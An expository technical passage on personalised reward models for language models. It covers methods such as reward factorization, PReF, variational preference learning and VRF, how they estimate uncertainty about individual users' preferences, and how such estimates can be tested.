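The quickest way to test Fay herself is to ask a question on which she and the group should disagree. Someone with a brevity weight of 0.9 would choose K over L with probability 0.95, while someone with a weight of 0.6 would do so with probability 0.40. If Fay chose the shorter answer in three such comparisons, the evidence would favour a weight of 0.9 over 0.6 by about 13 to 1.

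## How do personalised reward models for language models handle uncertainty?

So far, someone has had to choose the features of an answer, here brevity and depth, before the system could learn how much Ana values each. Reward models for chatbots usually have no list of features. The standard kind is a language model with a new final layer. It reads a question and an answer and returns one score, the reward, which is the same for every user. Training a separate model for each user would let the scores differ, but it takes too many comparisons per person. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, models trained on a single user's comparisons needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance.

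Reward factorization needs far fewer. The network returns several scores for each answer instead of one. Every user shares these scores but has their own weights for combining them, much as in the film model by Houlsby and colleagues:

reward for user u = w_u1 × φ_1(x) + … + w_uJ × φ_J(x) = w_u·φ(x).

This has the same form as Ana's utility, but the network has learned the features from many users' comparisons. One of the paper's datasets has 84 users and 100 pairs of answers, so a table of each user's reward difference for each pair would have 8,400 cells. With eight shared functions, eight weights per user and eight values per pair determine every cell, for a total of 84 × 8 + 8 × 100 = 1,472 numbers. A new user adds only eight unknown weights, because the shared functions are already fixed. The sampling methods and measures described earlier apply to those weights.

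The shared functions can still leave out something a user cares about. Adding functions makes this less likely but means estimating more weights for each new user. In tests with 40 answers per user, using more than six functions brought little improvement.

The choice of axes for learned features is also arbitrary. We could replace brevity and depth with their sum and their difference, and adjust everyone's weights to match, without changing any rewards. Ana's two weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.141, would become one weight known to be exactly 0.5 and another with a standard deviation of 0.141. The standard deviation of a single weight therefore means little in these models, but the uncertainty about the difference in reward between two particular answers is the same with either set of features.

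### Point estimates: LoRe and PAL

*LoRe* requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, then picks the weights that make the user's answers most probable. The resulting estimate doesn't show how many answers it was based on or how many other weights would have fitted almost as well. After Ana's first answer, this method would give brevity a weight of exactly 1, and it could give the same estimate after twenty answers in favour of brevity.

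Point estimates can still predict well. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of new users' choices in PRISM, a collection of ratings that people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model. LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per new user on average. But it doesn't indicate which of those users' preferences it has estimated reliably.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person has an ideal answer. It places answers and ideals in a learned space and rates an answer higher the closer it is to the user's ideal. Each ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by all users, so a new user again needs only a short list of weights. Using distance lets PAL represent someone who likes medium-length answers best, which a single weight on length can't do. A second version replaces distance with a weighted sum of shared scores,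 which makes it a form of reward factorization.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, most simulated users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Given ten comparisons from each new user, the larger PAL model predicted 91.6% of their choices. An earlier personalised method predicted only about 55%, although it scored 91% on the users it was trained on. This test is easy because only length matters and users have only two tastes. PAL also produces just one set of weights for each new user.

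### PReF: error bars from logistic regression

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, adds a measure of uncertainty at little cost. Once the shared functions are fixed, estimating a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Let d_i be the feature vector of the answer the user chose in comparison i minus that of the one they rejected. PReF chooses the weights w that maximise

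log σ(w·d_1) + … + log σ(w·d_n) − (β/2) × |w|².

The last term penalises large weights. It has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/β, so w is the most probable set of weights under that prior.

How sharply the fit worsens as we move away from w depends on the direction, and a matrix called the Hessian records this:

H = p_1(1 − p_1) d_1d_1ᵀ + … + p_n(1 − p_n) d_nd_nᵀ + βI,

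where p_i is the predicted probability of the user's choice in comparison i and I is the identity matrix. Each answer adds to H in the direction of the features it compared, and an answer with an obvious winner adds very little. PReF treats every w′ with (w′ − w)ᵀH(w′ − w) ≤ ζ² as still plausible. These weights fill an ellipsoid around w that is narrow in the directions the answers have covered and long in the others.

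For a new pair with feature difference d, PReF asks how wrong its predicted reward difference could be if the true weights were anywhere in the ellipsoid. Write v = H^(1/2)(w′ − w), so that the length of v is at most ζ. The error is then v·H^(−1/2)d, which is largest when v points in the same direction as H^(−1/2)d. This gives

largest error = ζ × √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

The square root is the length of d measured with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. It is also the standard deviation of the reward difference under the Laplace approximation, whose covariance matrix is H⁻¹. Multiplying by ζ turns this standard deviation into a guaranteed bound, but the value of ζ that the proof supports grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the interval is probably too wide to be useful. The size of ζ doesn't affect which questions are chosen, because it is the same for every pair.

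Suppose there are two shared functions, β is 0.1, and a user has compared four pairs whose answers differed by 1 point on the first function and not at all on the second. If the user chose the higher-scoring answer in two of the four pairs, the estimated weight on the first function is 0 and every p_i is one half. The diagonal entries of H are then 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1 and 0.1. The square root is 0.95 for another pair that differs by 1 point only on the first function, and 3.2 for a pair that differs by 1 point only on the second. PReF would therefore select the second pair next, and the user's choice would reduce its square root from 3.2 to about 2.1.

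PReF chooses its next question by finding the direction in which the ellipsoid is longest and generating two responses that differ in that direction. This rule leaves out the factor p(1 − p) for the new pair, so it ignores how predictable the user's choice is and can select a comparison with a near-certain result, which information gain would avoid. In simulations, PReF still reached with 15 answers a level of performance that took more than 40 answers with random questions.

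The paper puts the number of questions needed at 10 to 20. This is based partly on a test in which a language model simulated users with two traits each, such as liking concise or formal answers. Personalised answers beat the original model's answers 77% of the time after 5 questions, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. PAL reached 61% after 20.

The test with real people had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers with a background in science or engineering. Each made 30 comparisons. PReF chose the first 15 to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, which used random questions, the volunteer compared a standard GPT-4o answer with a personalised revision of it. Participants didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some preferred it almost every time,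 while others were close to indifferent.

This is good evidence that functions learned entirely from simulated users can capture something about real ones. But only the personalised answers were revisions, so revising may account for part of their advantage. A comparison with answers revised for a different user would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of revision. The study also doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate. PReF uses them only to select questions. It then personalises answers with the single estimate w, which is reasonable when only expected reward matters.

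### When the model ignores the user

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a distribution for each user without solving a new regression. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a list of numbers, z, which stands for the user's tastes. A second network, the decoder, takes an answer together with z and returns a reward. Because the decoder can combine them in any way, z is not a list of preference weights. Training maximises

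average of log P(chosen answer preferred | z) − β × KL(user's Gaussian, standard Gaussian),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the encoder from inventing a precise description of someone who has hardly answered anything.

The encoder can also reduce the penalty to zero by returning the standard Gaussian for every user. The decoder then learns to ignore z and predict whatever most users like. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models that pair an encoder with a decoder. Kim and Kim (2026) identified it in preference learning in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They suggest that it happens partly because noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into z, which makes z unreliable early in training, and partly because the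 decoder sees both answers in full and can predict many choices without z.

A collapsed model's uncertainty estimates are especially misleading because they look properly cautious. Its uncertainty is wide for every user and never narrows, even for a user who has made hundreds of consistent choices, so the posterior contraction is zero for everyone.

Training can also fail when the encoder starts returning undefined values for the mean of z, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) found in two simulated robot tasks. This failure is easier to notice than collapse, because a collapsed model still gives plausible rewards.

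### The swap test

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every one of a user's comparisons, then running the encoder on both the original and swapped sets. If the encoder returns the same Gaussian for both, its output does not depend on which answers the user chose. The test requires no new answers and no knowledge of the user's true preferences.

The first test used an artificial dataset in which everyone ranks birds first and rabbits last, but some prefer dogs to cats and others prefer cats to dogs. With a smaller language model, the encoder separated the two groups. Swapping the answers reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance almost unchanged. With a larger language model, the encoder collapsed, and swapping the answers changed neither the mean nor the variance.

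For a linear reward, Bayes' rule gives this mirror image. Swapping every answer replaces σ(w·d_i) with σ(−w·d_i), so the new likelihood at w is the old likelihood at −w. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior flips too, which negates its mean and keeps its variance. (Ana's posterior couldn't flip like this because her weights can't be negative.) Passing the test shows that the encoder responds to the answers, but not that the decoder uses z well or that the variance is the right size.

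The repair, swap-guided preference learning, builds the mirror image into training. If μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the invented opposite, it adds the penalty

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where η sets how much the variances matter. The penalty is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same one. It depends only on direction, so two tiny mirrored means satisfy it as well as two large ones.

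The repair also passes the Gaussian through two rounds of shifting and rescaling, which can give it a more complicated shape, because a single Gaussian may be too simple to describe a user's tastes. Information that reverses under a swap controls only the shifts, and information that stays the same controls only the rescaling. Finally, the decoder also uses z to adjust its representation of each answer, which gives z more influence when it is informative.

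Kim and Kim tested the method on simulated users who each judged chatbot answers by one criterion. In one dataset the criterion was either helpfulness or honesty, and in another it could also be truthfulness or following instructions. The table shows the share of choices predicted correctly.

| Criteria and model size | Single reward | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
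| Two, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two, 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four, 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four, 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four criteria, the original method collapsed at every penalty strength tested and was no more accurate than a single reward for everyone. With two criteria and the settings in the table, about 90% of the numbers in z varied noticeably between users, so the method had not collapsed, but it was still hardly more accurate than a single reward. A system can therefore respond to each user's answers without learning anything useful from them, so designers should check how accurate its predictions are as well as how much z varies.

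Removing the swap penalty reduced accuracy on four criteria from 61.6% to 58.5% with the smaller language model, but only from 62.2% to 62.1% with the larger one. When each user supplied only two to four comparisons, instead of up to eight, the repaired method was only slightly better than a single reward, scoring 58.1% against 56.9%. Flipping a quarter of the answers hardly affected the smaller model, which still scored 61.4%. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether a wide distribution for a user predicts larger errors.

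Another response is to replace z with words. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a summary of each user, which the reward model takes as input. This improved accuracy by 11–77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model. Users can also read and correct the summary, which they couldn't do with a thousand unexplained numbers. But the summary is still a single description, and unless it includes a measure of confidence, we can't tell whether "prefers short answers" is based on two choices or two hundred.

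### Variational Reward Factorization

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) is a 2026 method that combines shared reward functions with a distribution for each user. It works in four steps.

In VRF, an encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian in a 64-dimensional space. VRF then multiplies these Gaussians together, which applies the same precision weighting that combined Fay's own estimate with her group's average.

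As in Fay's case, the result gets narrower whether or not the Gaussians agree. The encoder can allow for inconsistent answers only by making the individual Gaussians wider.

Next, VRF compares the user's Gaussian with those of the shared bases. Each basis has a reward function φ_k and its own Gaussian in the same space. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians whose dimensions are independent, its square is

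sum of (difference in means)² + sum of (difference in standard deviations)²,

with both sums over the 64 dimensions. Closer bases get larger weights, and the weights sum to 1. If every basis has the same spread, the second sum is the same for all of them, so the user's uncertainty doesn't affect which basis is closest.

For a pair of answers, let Δ_k be the difference in reward according to basis k. VRF calculates a mean and a variance:

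m = w_1Δ_1 + … + w_KΔ_K,
s² = w_1(Δ_1 − m)² + … + w_K(Δ_K − m)².

Finally, it predicts the user's choice with σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8)), the formula derived earlier for a preference with Gaussian uncertainty. Training on this probability reduces the influence of high-variance comparisons. When the mean is 1, a variance of 4 reduces a comparison's effect on the mean by about a fifth, and a variance of 100 by about three quarters.

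The training objective has two further terms. One keeps the bases apart, and the other pulls each user's Gaussian towards the mixture of all the bases' Gaussians, a form of shrinkage towards several groups instead of one average. For a new user, the encoder produces the weights in a single pass, which took 0.6 milliseconds once the language model had processed the comparisons. Methods that fit the weights by optimisation took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

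### Does it predict better?

VRF was compared with earlier methods on three datasets. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, each with a different weighting of ten existing reward models. TL;DR contains real annotators' choices between summaries, and PRISM contains real people's ratings of chatbot answers. The table shows accuracy for new users, who supplied 9 comparisons on PersonalLLM, 50 on TL;DR and about 10 on PRISM. The PersonalLLM figures are for the most diverse population, and the TL;DR figures are for models trained with 150 comparisons from each of 20 other annotators.

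| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

On PersonalLLM, a single reward model for all users beat every earlier personalised method. PReF did worst on new users, at 81.1%, although it scored 94.4% on users it had trained on. The single model did this well partly because each test pair consists of the best and worst of eight answers according to the user's weights. It was 90.5% accurate, so even users with very different weights mostly agree on such pairs.

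The ranking was reversed in *LoRe*, where LoRe scored 93.3% on new PersonalLLM users and the single model scored 86.4%. The single model in *LoRe* could learn only a linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, whereas VRF's developers fine-tuned their baseline. The stronger baseline may explain part of the reversal. Small differences between personalised methods therefore mean little unless the non-personalised model has had the same capacity to learn.

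VRF's advantage over the single model was much smaller with real people, at 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. The TL;DR result varied by about a point between training runs and was based on only 20 new users. VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when new users had supplied just one comparison. One comparison gives very little information about a person, so most of that lead probably comes from better use of other users' preferences.

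Increasing the language model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM only from 60.9% to 61.6%, averaged over new and existing users. Response noise must account for some of the remaining errors on real choices, but probably not all. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where an oracle scores nearly perfectly, Gemini 3 Flash, the best frontier model tested, scored below 76% in every domain.

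VRF's developers removed or replaced its parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The accuracies from these tests are averages over new and existing users.

| Version | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| Nothing to keep bases apart | 91.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| No pull towards the bases | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
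| Standard Gaussian as the prior | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| Plain average instead of product | 94.9% | 62.2% | 61.1% |

VRF uses a product to weigh a user's comparisons by how informative they are. Replacing it with a plain average made the least difference on all three datasets, so most of VRF's advantage seems to come from elsewhere. The special loss clearly helps, but a loss that plays down some comparisons can improve training even if its variance isn't a good measure of uncertainty.

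VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated than the single model's in three of the four settings its developers tested. Calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM and from 0.016 to 0.010 on PersonalLLM. On TL;DR, it fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 comparisons per training user. With 150, it rose from 0.116 to 0.122, well within the variation between runs. In that last setting, VRF picked the right answer 63% of the time, but its cross-entropy was 0.72, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always assigning a probability of one half.

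This comparison can't show that the variance was responsible for the gains. VRF differs from the single model in several ways, and more accurate predictions can improve calibration without any correction for uncertainty. Testing VRF's calibration with the ordinary loss would have isolated the effect.

### What VRF's variance measures

The variance s² measures how much the bases disagree about a pair, with more weight on the bases closest to the user. It is zero if one basis has all the weight, and it tends to grow as the weights spread out. VRF treats it as uncertainty about the user's preference. But a user's weights may be spread out simply because they have mixed tastes.

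Suppose there are two bases, and the reward difference between two answers is +3 under the first and −1 under the second. Hana's answers to hundreds of questions establish that her tastes are an equal mixture of the two. Ivan is new, and he is equally likely to have entirely the first taste or entirely the second. VRF could reasonably give both Hana and Ivan weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Jo has given three answers, all of which fit the first basis, but there is still a 20% chance that she has the second taste. If her Gaussian is wide but much closer to the first basis, her weight on that basis could be almost 1.

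| User | Weights | Variance s² | VRF's probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Ivan | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Jo | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The last column averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the preferences each user might still plausibly have. A variance of 4 is right for Ivan, and VRF's small error comes from the Gaussian approximation. That variance is too large for Hana, whose preference is known exactly. She favours the first answer by 1 point, so her probability should be σ(1) = 0.73. VRF understates the uncertainty about Jo because it ignores how little she has said.

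The formula for s² would be correct if the weights were the probabilities that a person belongs to different groups. In reward factorization, the weights are the proportions in which one person combines several tastes. Both readings give the same mean reward, so confusing them doesn't change which response wins, only the stated confidence and how much each comparison counts in training.

Training can partly compensate. The network might learn a separate basis for people like Hana, or bases that disagree less. Making all the rewards larger wouldn't be enough, because the mean and the standard deviation would grow together. With Hana's weights and the same ratio of 3 to −1, VRF's probability cannot exceed 0.69. People with mixed tastes may also have less influence on the learned bases, because their comparisons tend to have a higher variance.

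VRF has a more suitable measure, the spread of the user's own Gaussian. Among the PRISM users its developers examined, one was in Jo's situation, with only 3 comparisons that pointed mainly to one basis, and had a large spread (0.75) despite that consistency. Another, whose 10 comparisons pointed to five bases, had a spread of 0.56, larger than that of a user whose 10 comparisons pointed to only two. So varied tastes can raise this measure too, although it doesn't have to be high for a user with mixed tastes who has made many comparisons.

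The developers grouped new users by this spread, and VRF was the most accurate method in every group. But the spread affects a predicted probability only through the weights. The developers didn't separately test users whose tastes were mixed but well established.

One direct way to use the spread would be to draw many points from the user's Gaussian, convert each into weights, and calculate the reward difference under each set. Hana's draws would all give nearly the same weights, so the variance would be close to zero and the probability close to 0.73. Jo's draws would sometimes land nearer the second basis, which would lower her probability from 0.95. Ivan would remain difficult because a single Gaussian would make him look like someone with mixed tastes, as with Eva's two clusters.

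## Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

After three answers, Ana's posterior puts 90% of its probability between 0.46 and 0.94. This interval is right if her errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, if the model assumes the right amount of noise, and if she cares only about brevity and depth. Designers can test such intervals on simulated users, whose weights they know, but with real users they can test only the model's predictions of their answers.

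### Invented users

A coverage test, like the one Shen and colleagues ran on their sampler, needs several hundred simulated users. With 500 users, the share of 90% intervals that contain the true weights has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a result of 85% would be a clear failure.

A more sensitive version ranks each true weight among 99 independent samples from that user's posterior. If the posteriors are right, all 100 positions are equally likely. Too many true weights at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide.

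If the simulated answers come from the same model that the system fits, both tests check only the computation. Coverage is also averaged over users, so it can hide failures for unusual ones. The Gaussian model that shrank Fay's estimate towards her group has exactly 90% coverage when the group is Gaussian, but for people like her, with a true weight of 0.9 and equally noisy answers, its 90% interval contains the true weight only about 1% of the time. A useful test therefore includes users who are unlikely under the prior and reports their coverage separately.

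### Held-back answers

With real users, designers can hold back some answers and see how well the model predicts them. To compute calibration error, they group the predictions by predicted probability and average the gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Log loss, the cross-entropy used earlier, is the average negative log-likelihood of the held-back answers. Lower values are better for all three measures.

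Suppose a model names the likelier choice in 100 comparisons and is right in 75 of them.

| Stated probability | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 every time | 0 | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The last row is for a model that always gives the first option a probability of one half. If the options appear in random order, this model is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which option the user prefers. The Brier score and log loss reveal this. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Giving 99% to the wrong option results in a log loss of 4.6, compared with a Brier score of 0.98.

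One person rarely gives enough answers for a calibration test, since a frequency based on 20 answers is typically off by about 0.1. Pooling answers across users provides enough data, but it lets overconfidence about some users cancel underconfidence about others. If half the users follow the model's prediction 95% of the time and the other half 55%, a model that states 0.75 for everyone has a pooled calibration error of zero, even though its estimate is off by 0.2 for every user.

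### Calibrated predictions from the wrong weights

M beats N under any weights, so held-out questions of that kind can't reveal a wrong estimate. A model that was certain Ana's weight on brevity was 0.1 would pass the test, but it would give K a 0.3% chance of beating L, whereas a weight of 0.7 gives K a 67% chance.

Answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model can identify the weights, but only if the questions vary enough. Ge and colleagues discuss an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. However, error in each direction counts toward the bound in proportion to how much the questions varied in that direction, so an estimate can satisfy the bound and still be far from the truth in directions where the questions hardly varied.

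A model's predictions can also be calibrated when it misstates its residual uncertainty. For example, a model might treat every new user as another Ben, who is known to weigh brevity and depth equally, and so predict 0.5 for G against H. About half of new users do choose G, so the prediction is calibrated, even though the model assigns no uncertainty to the preferences of a stranger like Chloe.

Predicting two answers from the same person reveals the mistake. If new users are like Chloe, the chance that one of them picks G twice is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The model that treats every user as a Ben predicts 0.25. Scoring a user's held-back answers jointly can therefore reveal errors that scoring them one at a time can't. For the same reason, Variational Reward Factorization's improved calibration doesn't show that it describes each user correctly.

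### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models for language models. Three measure disagreement, either among 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, among 8 sets of adapters that adjust the language model itself, or among 20 versions of one fine-tuned model with random units switched off. The fourth applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a final linear layer.

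Each method gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu for a chosen β. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let W be the share of comparisons predicted correctly, C the share that are both confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong. The main score is

C / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

For a model with W = 0.8, C = 0.4 and F = 0.02, this gives 0.476 − 0.056 = 0.42. The score rewards confidence when the model is right and penalises it when the model is wrong.

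The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned from datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and were tested on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons. The Laplace method scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small networks on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been tuned on 26 million comparisons, and *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with such a model.

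Calibration error was mostly below 0.10. The bound calibration error, which measures how far the actual frequencies fall outside the predicted limits, was mostly below 0.04 but rose sharply for the small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model. Gains on the main score also shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

A low bound error is weak evidence, because limits of 0 and 1 would never fail. The definition of confidence can also count a certain preference as unconfident. K, which scores 10 and 2, is better than an answer that scores 9 and 1 by exactly 1 point under every one of Ana's samples. But each answer's own utility has a standard deviation of 1.13, so the two intervals overlap when β = 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Tests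 should therefore check the estimated uncertainty about the difference.

The four uncertainties are also not on a common scale. To save computation, the Laplace method leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Where the data outweigh the prior, its standard deviations are therefore at most half of what the full approximation would give. Its β is also 0.5, while two of the other methods use 2. These uncertainties may separate safe comparisons from doubtful ones well, but they shouldn't go into a formula that expects a variance. *RewardUQ* also studies one reward for everybody, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods would describe a single user with ten answers.

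### What the theorems promise

*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the coverage of its intervals for each user's ranking of the items approaches the right level as the data grow. It assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that each user's utilities depend smoothly on a few hidden features of the items, and that each user compares a random selection of pairs. For individual rankings, it also assumes that the number of dimensions the users share is known. Under these assumptions, if there are enough users, the number of answers needed from each one hardly depends on the number of items.

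The paper tested its intervals on simulated comparisons, using viewing data for 780 users and 40 short videos as the true preferences. Each user compared about 390 pairs, half of all those possible. Even with that many comparisons, one user's 95% interval for a video with a true rank of 13 or 14 ran from 2 to 20. The paper describes the intervals as covering the true ranks, but another of that user's intervals ran from 34 to 38 for a video with a true rank of 33. A single miss is consistent with a 95% guarantee, but confirming the guarantee would take more than one simulated dataset.

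*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* assumes one linear reward for everyone, with known features, but lets people differ in how consistently they answer, depending on traits such as age and familiarity with chatbots. The proof requires independent answers, questions that vary in every direction and a starting point close to the true values. The intervals are rightly wider than they would be if consistency were known, because the method must estimate consistency as well as reward.

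In simulations that met the modelling assumptions and had only five unknown parameters, the 95% intervals for four rewards covered the true values 91.7–94.3% of the time with 200 answers, about 92% with 400 and about 95% with 600. The paper then applies the method to PRISM, with roughly 2,100 parameters and 34,000 training comparisons, or about 16 comparisons per parameter. The smallest simulation had 40. The PRISM comparisons also aren't independent, because they come from about 1,500 people who each rated several responses to the same question. The 95% interval for how much more consistent people aged 35–44 are than a baseline group is 0.183 to 0.192, which looks too precise for a sample of about 1,500 people.

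### When the system chooses the questions

Choosing questions based on earlier answers violates the random-selection assumption. The ranking method divides each answer by the probability of asking the user about that pair. A system that always asks the most informative question gives every other pair a probability of zero, so the formula no longer applies. Choosing questions this way also violates the independence assumption in the reward-learning proof.

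Bayes' rule does not have this problem. The next question depends on Ana's weights only through her answers so far, so the probability of asking it is the same under every candidate w and cancels out of the posterior. The posterior is still correct if the model is correct and the calculation includes every answer that influenced the choice of question.

Adaptive questions can make a wrong model worse, though. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people with noisy answers, unstable weights, or decision rules that the model couldn't represent. Adaptive questions were still more efficient than random ones when only the answers were noisy. When the weights varied from question to question, adaptive questions helped only if the variation was small, and could do worse than random ones if it was large. Once a system has narrowed its search to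 one region, it asks few questions that could show the region is wrong.

Ge and colleagues prove that a system can recover the weights by repeating well-chosen questions and taking the majority answer. But the number of repetitions needed depends on how often people err, so the guarantee requires knowing the noise level.

### The wrong noise level

A small calculation shows how the consistency a model assumes affects its estimates. Suppose someone makes 40 choices between a briefer answer and a deeper one. Her weight on brevity is b and her weight on depth is 1 − b. The briefer answer leads by 10(1 − t) points on brevity and trails by 10t on depth, so its utility is ahead by 10(b − t). The values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The most probable b is very nearly the share of questions on which she picked the briefer answer, whatever consistency the model assumes.

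Suppose that b is 0.5 and her consistency is 1. Adding up p(1 − p) over the 40 questions gives a variance of about 4 for the number of briefer choices, so the standard deviation is about 2 answers in 40, or 0.05 for the estimate. A model that assumes a consistency of 3 treats far fewer of the choices as uncertain. It calculates a variance of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.029 for the estimate. Its estimate is the same, but its 90% interval contains the true weight only 66% of the time.

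Collecting more answers doesn't fix this. With 400 questions, the reported figure falls to 0.009 and the true one to 0.016, so coverage stays at 66%. Assuming too much noise makes the interval too wide, which is safer for Ana but would reduce her influence in a system that weights people by precision.

### Missing features

Now suppose the model has the right noise level, but every deeper answer also contains a worked example, which is worth 1 extra point to her. The briefer answer is then ahead by only 10(b − t) − 1, or 10(b − 0.1 − t). The model doesn't record examples, so its estimate of b settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

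| Questions | Reported standard deviation | Chance that the 90% interval contains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 74% |
| 40 | 0.050 | 36% |
| 160 | 0.025 | 1% |

In this case, more answers make the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. Testing on held-back answers of the same kind would not reveal the error, because a weight of 0.4 with no bonus for examples predicts exactly the same choices as a weight of 0.5 with a 1-point bonus. The error appears only when the chatbot writes a deep answer without an example or adds an example to a short one.

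### People who change their answers

All these calculations assume that there is one fixed set of weights. The 68% repeat rate for chatbot comparisons doesn't show whether this is true, because a single repeat can't show whether the answers that differed were slips or changes of mind.

Studies of moral choices have tested whether people's preferences are stable, usually by asking which of two patients should receive a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave participants the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks, with the details in different orders. Models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may change how they decide, as well as making occasional mistakes.

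*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that can separate changes in preference from response noise. Its 1,410 participants chose between patients described by eight features, such as the number of dependants and the years of life a transplant would add. Not all participants completed the five sessions, and several failed attention checks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Reversals within a session are mostly response noise. If people reverse their answers noticeably more often between sessions, noise alone can't explain the difference.

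Some preferences change while the person is answering. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of the same kind of decision, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. Two changed their minds about dependants when asked for their reasons. Another began to treat weekly working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. The answers a participant gives before and after such a change are evidence about different weights.

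A model with fixed weights averages over changes in a person's preferences, and its uncertainty estimate shrinks as it does so. Suppose someone's weight on brevity is 0.7 for 40 of the evenly spread questions and then drops to 0.4 for another 10. The estimate will be about 0.64, with a 90% interval from 0.57 to 0.71, which excludes the person's current weight of 0.4.

### Three replies

The simplest way to handle an unknown noise level is to estimate it for each user, by sampling her consistency together with the weights. Repeated questions help, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a user repeats 68% of 20 choices, the 90% interval for her true repeat rate runs from about 51% to 85%, which fits someone who picks the favoured answer between 57% and 92% of the time. Pooling data across users narrows the range, but it treats an unusually erratic person as more consistent than she is.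 Repeating a question within minutes also understates the noise if the user remembers her first answer.

A model can allow for changing preferences by letting the weights drift, which means adding variance to the posterior between sessions so that old answers gradually count for less. If Ana's weight on brevity typically moves by 0.05 a week, ten weeks without an answer raise the variance of its estimate from 0.02 to 0.02 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.045, and the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.21. The rate of drift is also unknown, but designers can estimate it by repeating questions and measuring how much more often answers reverse between sessions than within one. Without repeated questions, drift is easy to confuse with noise.

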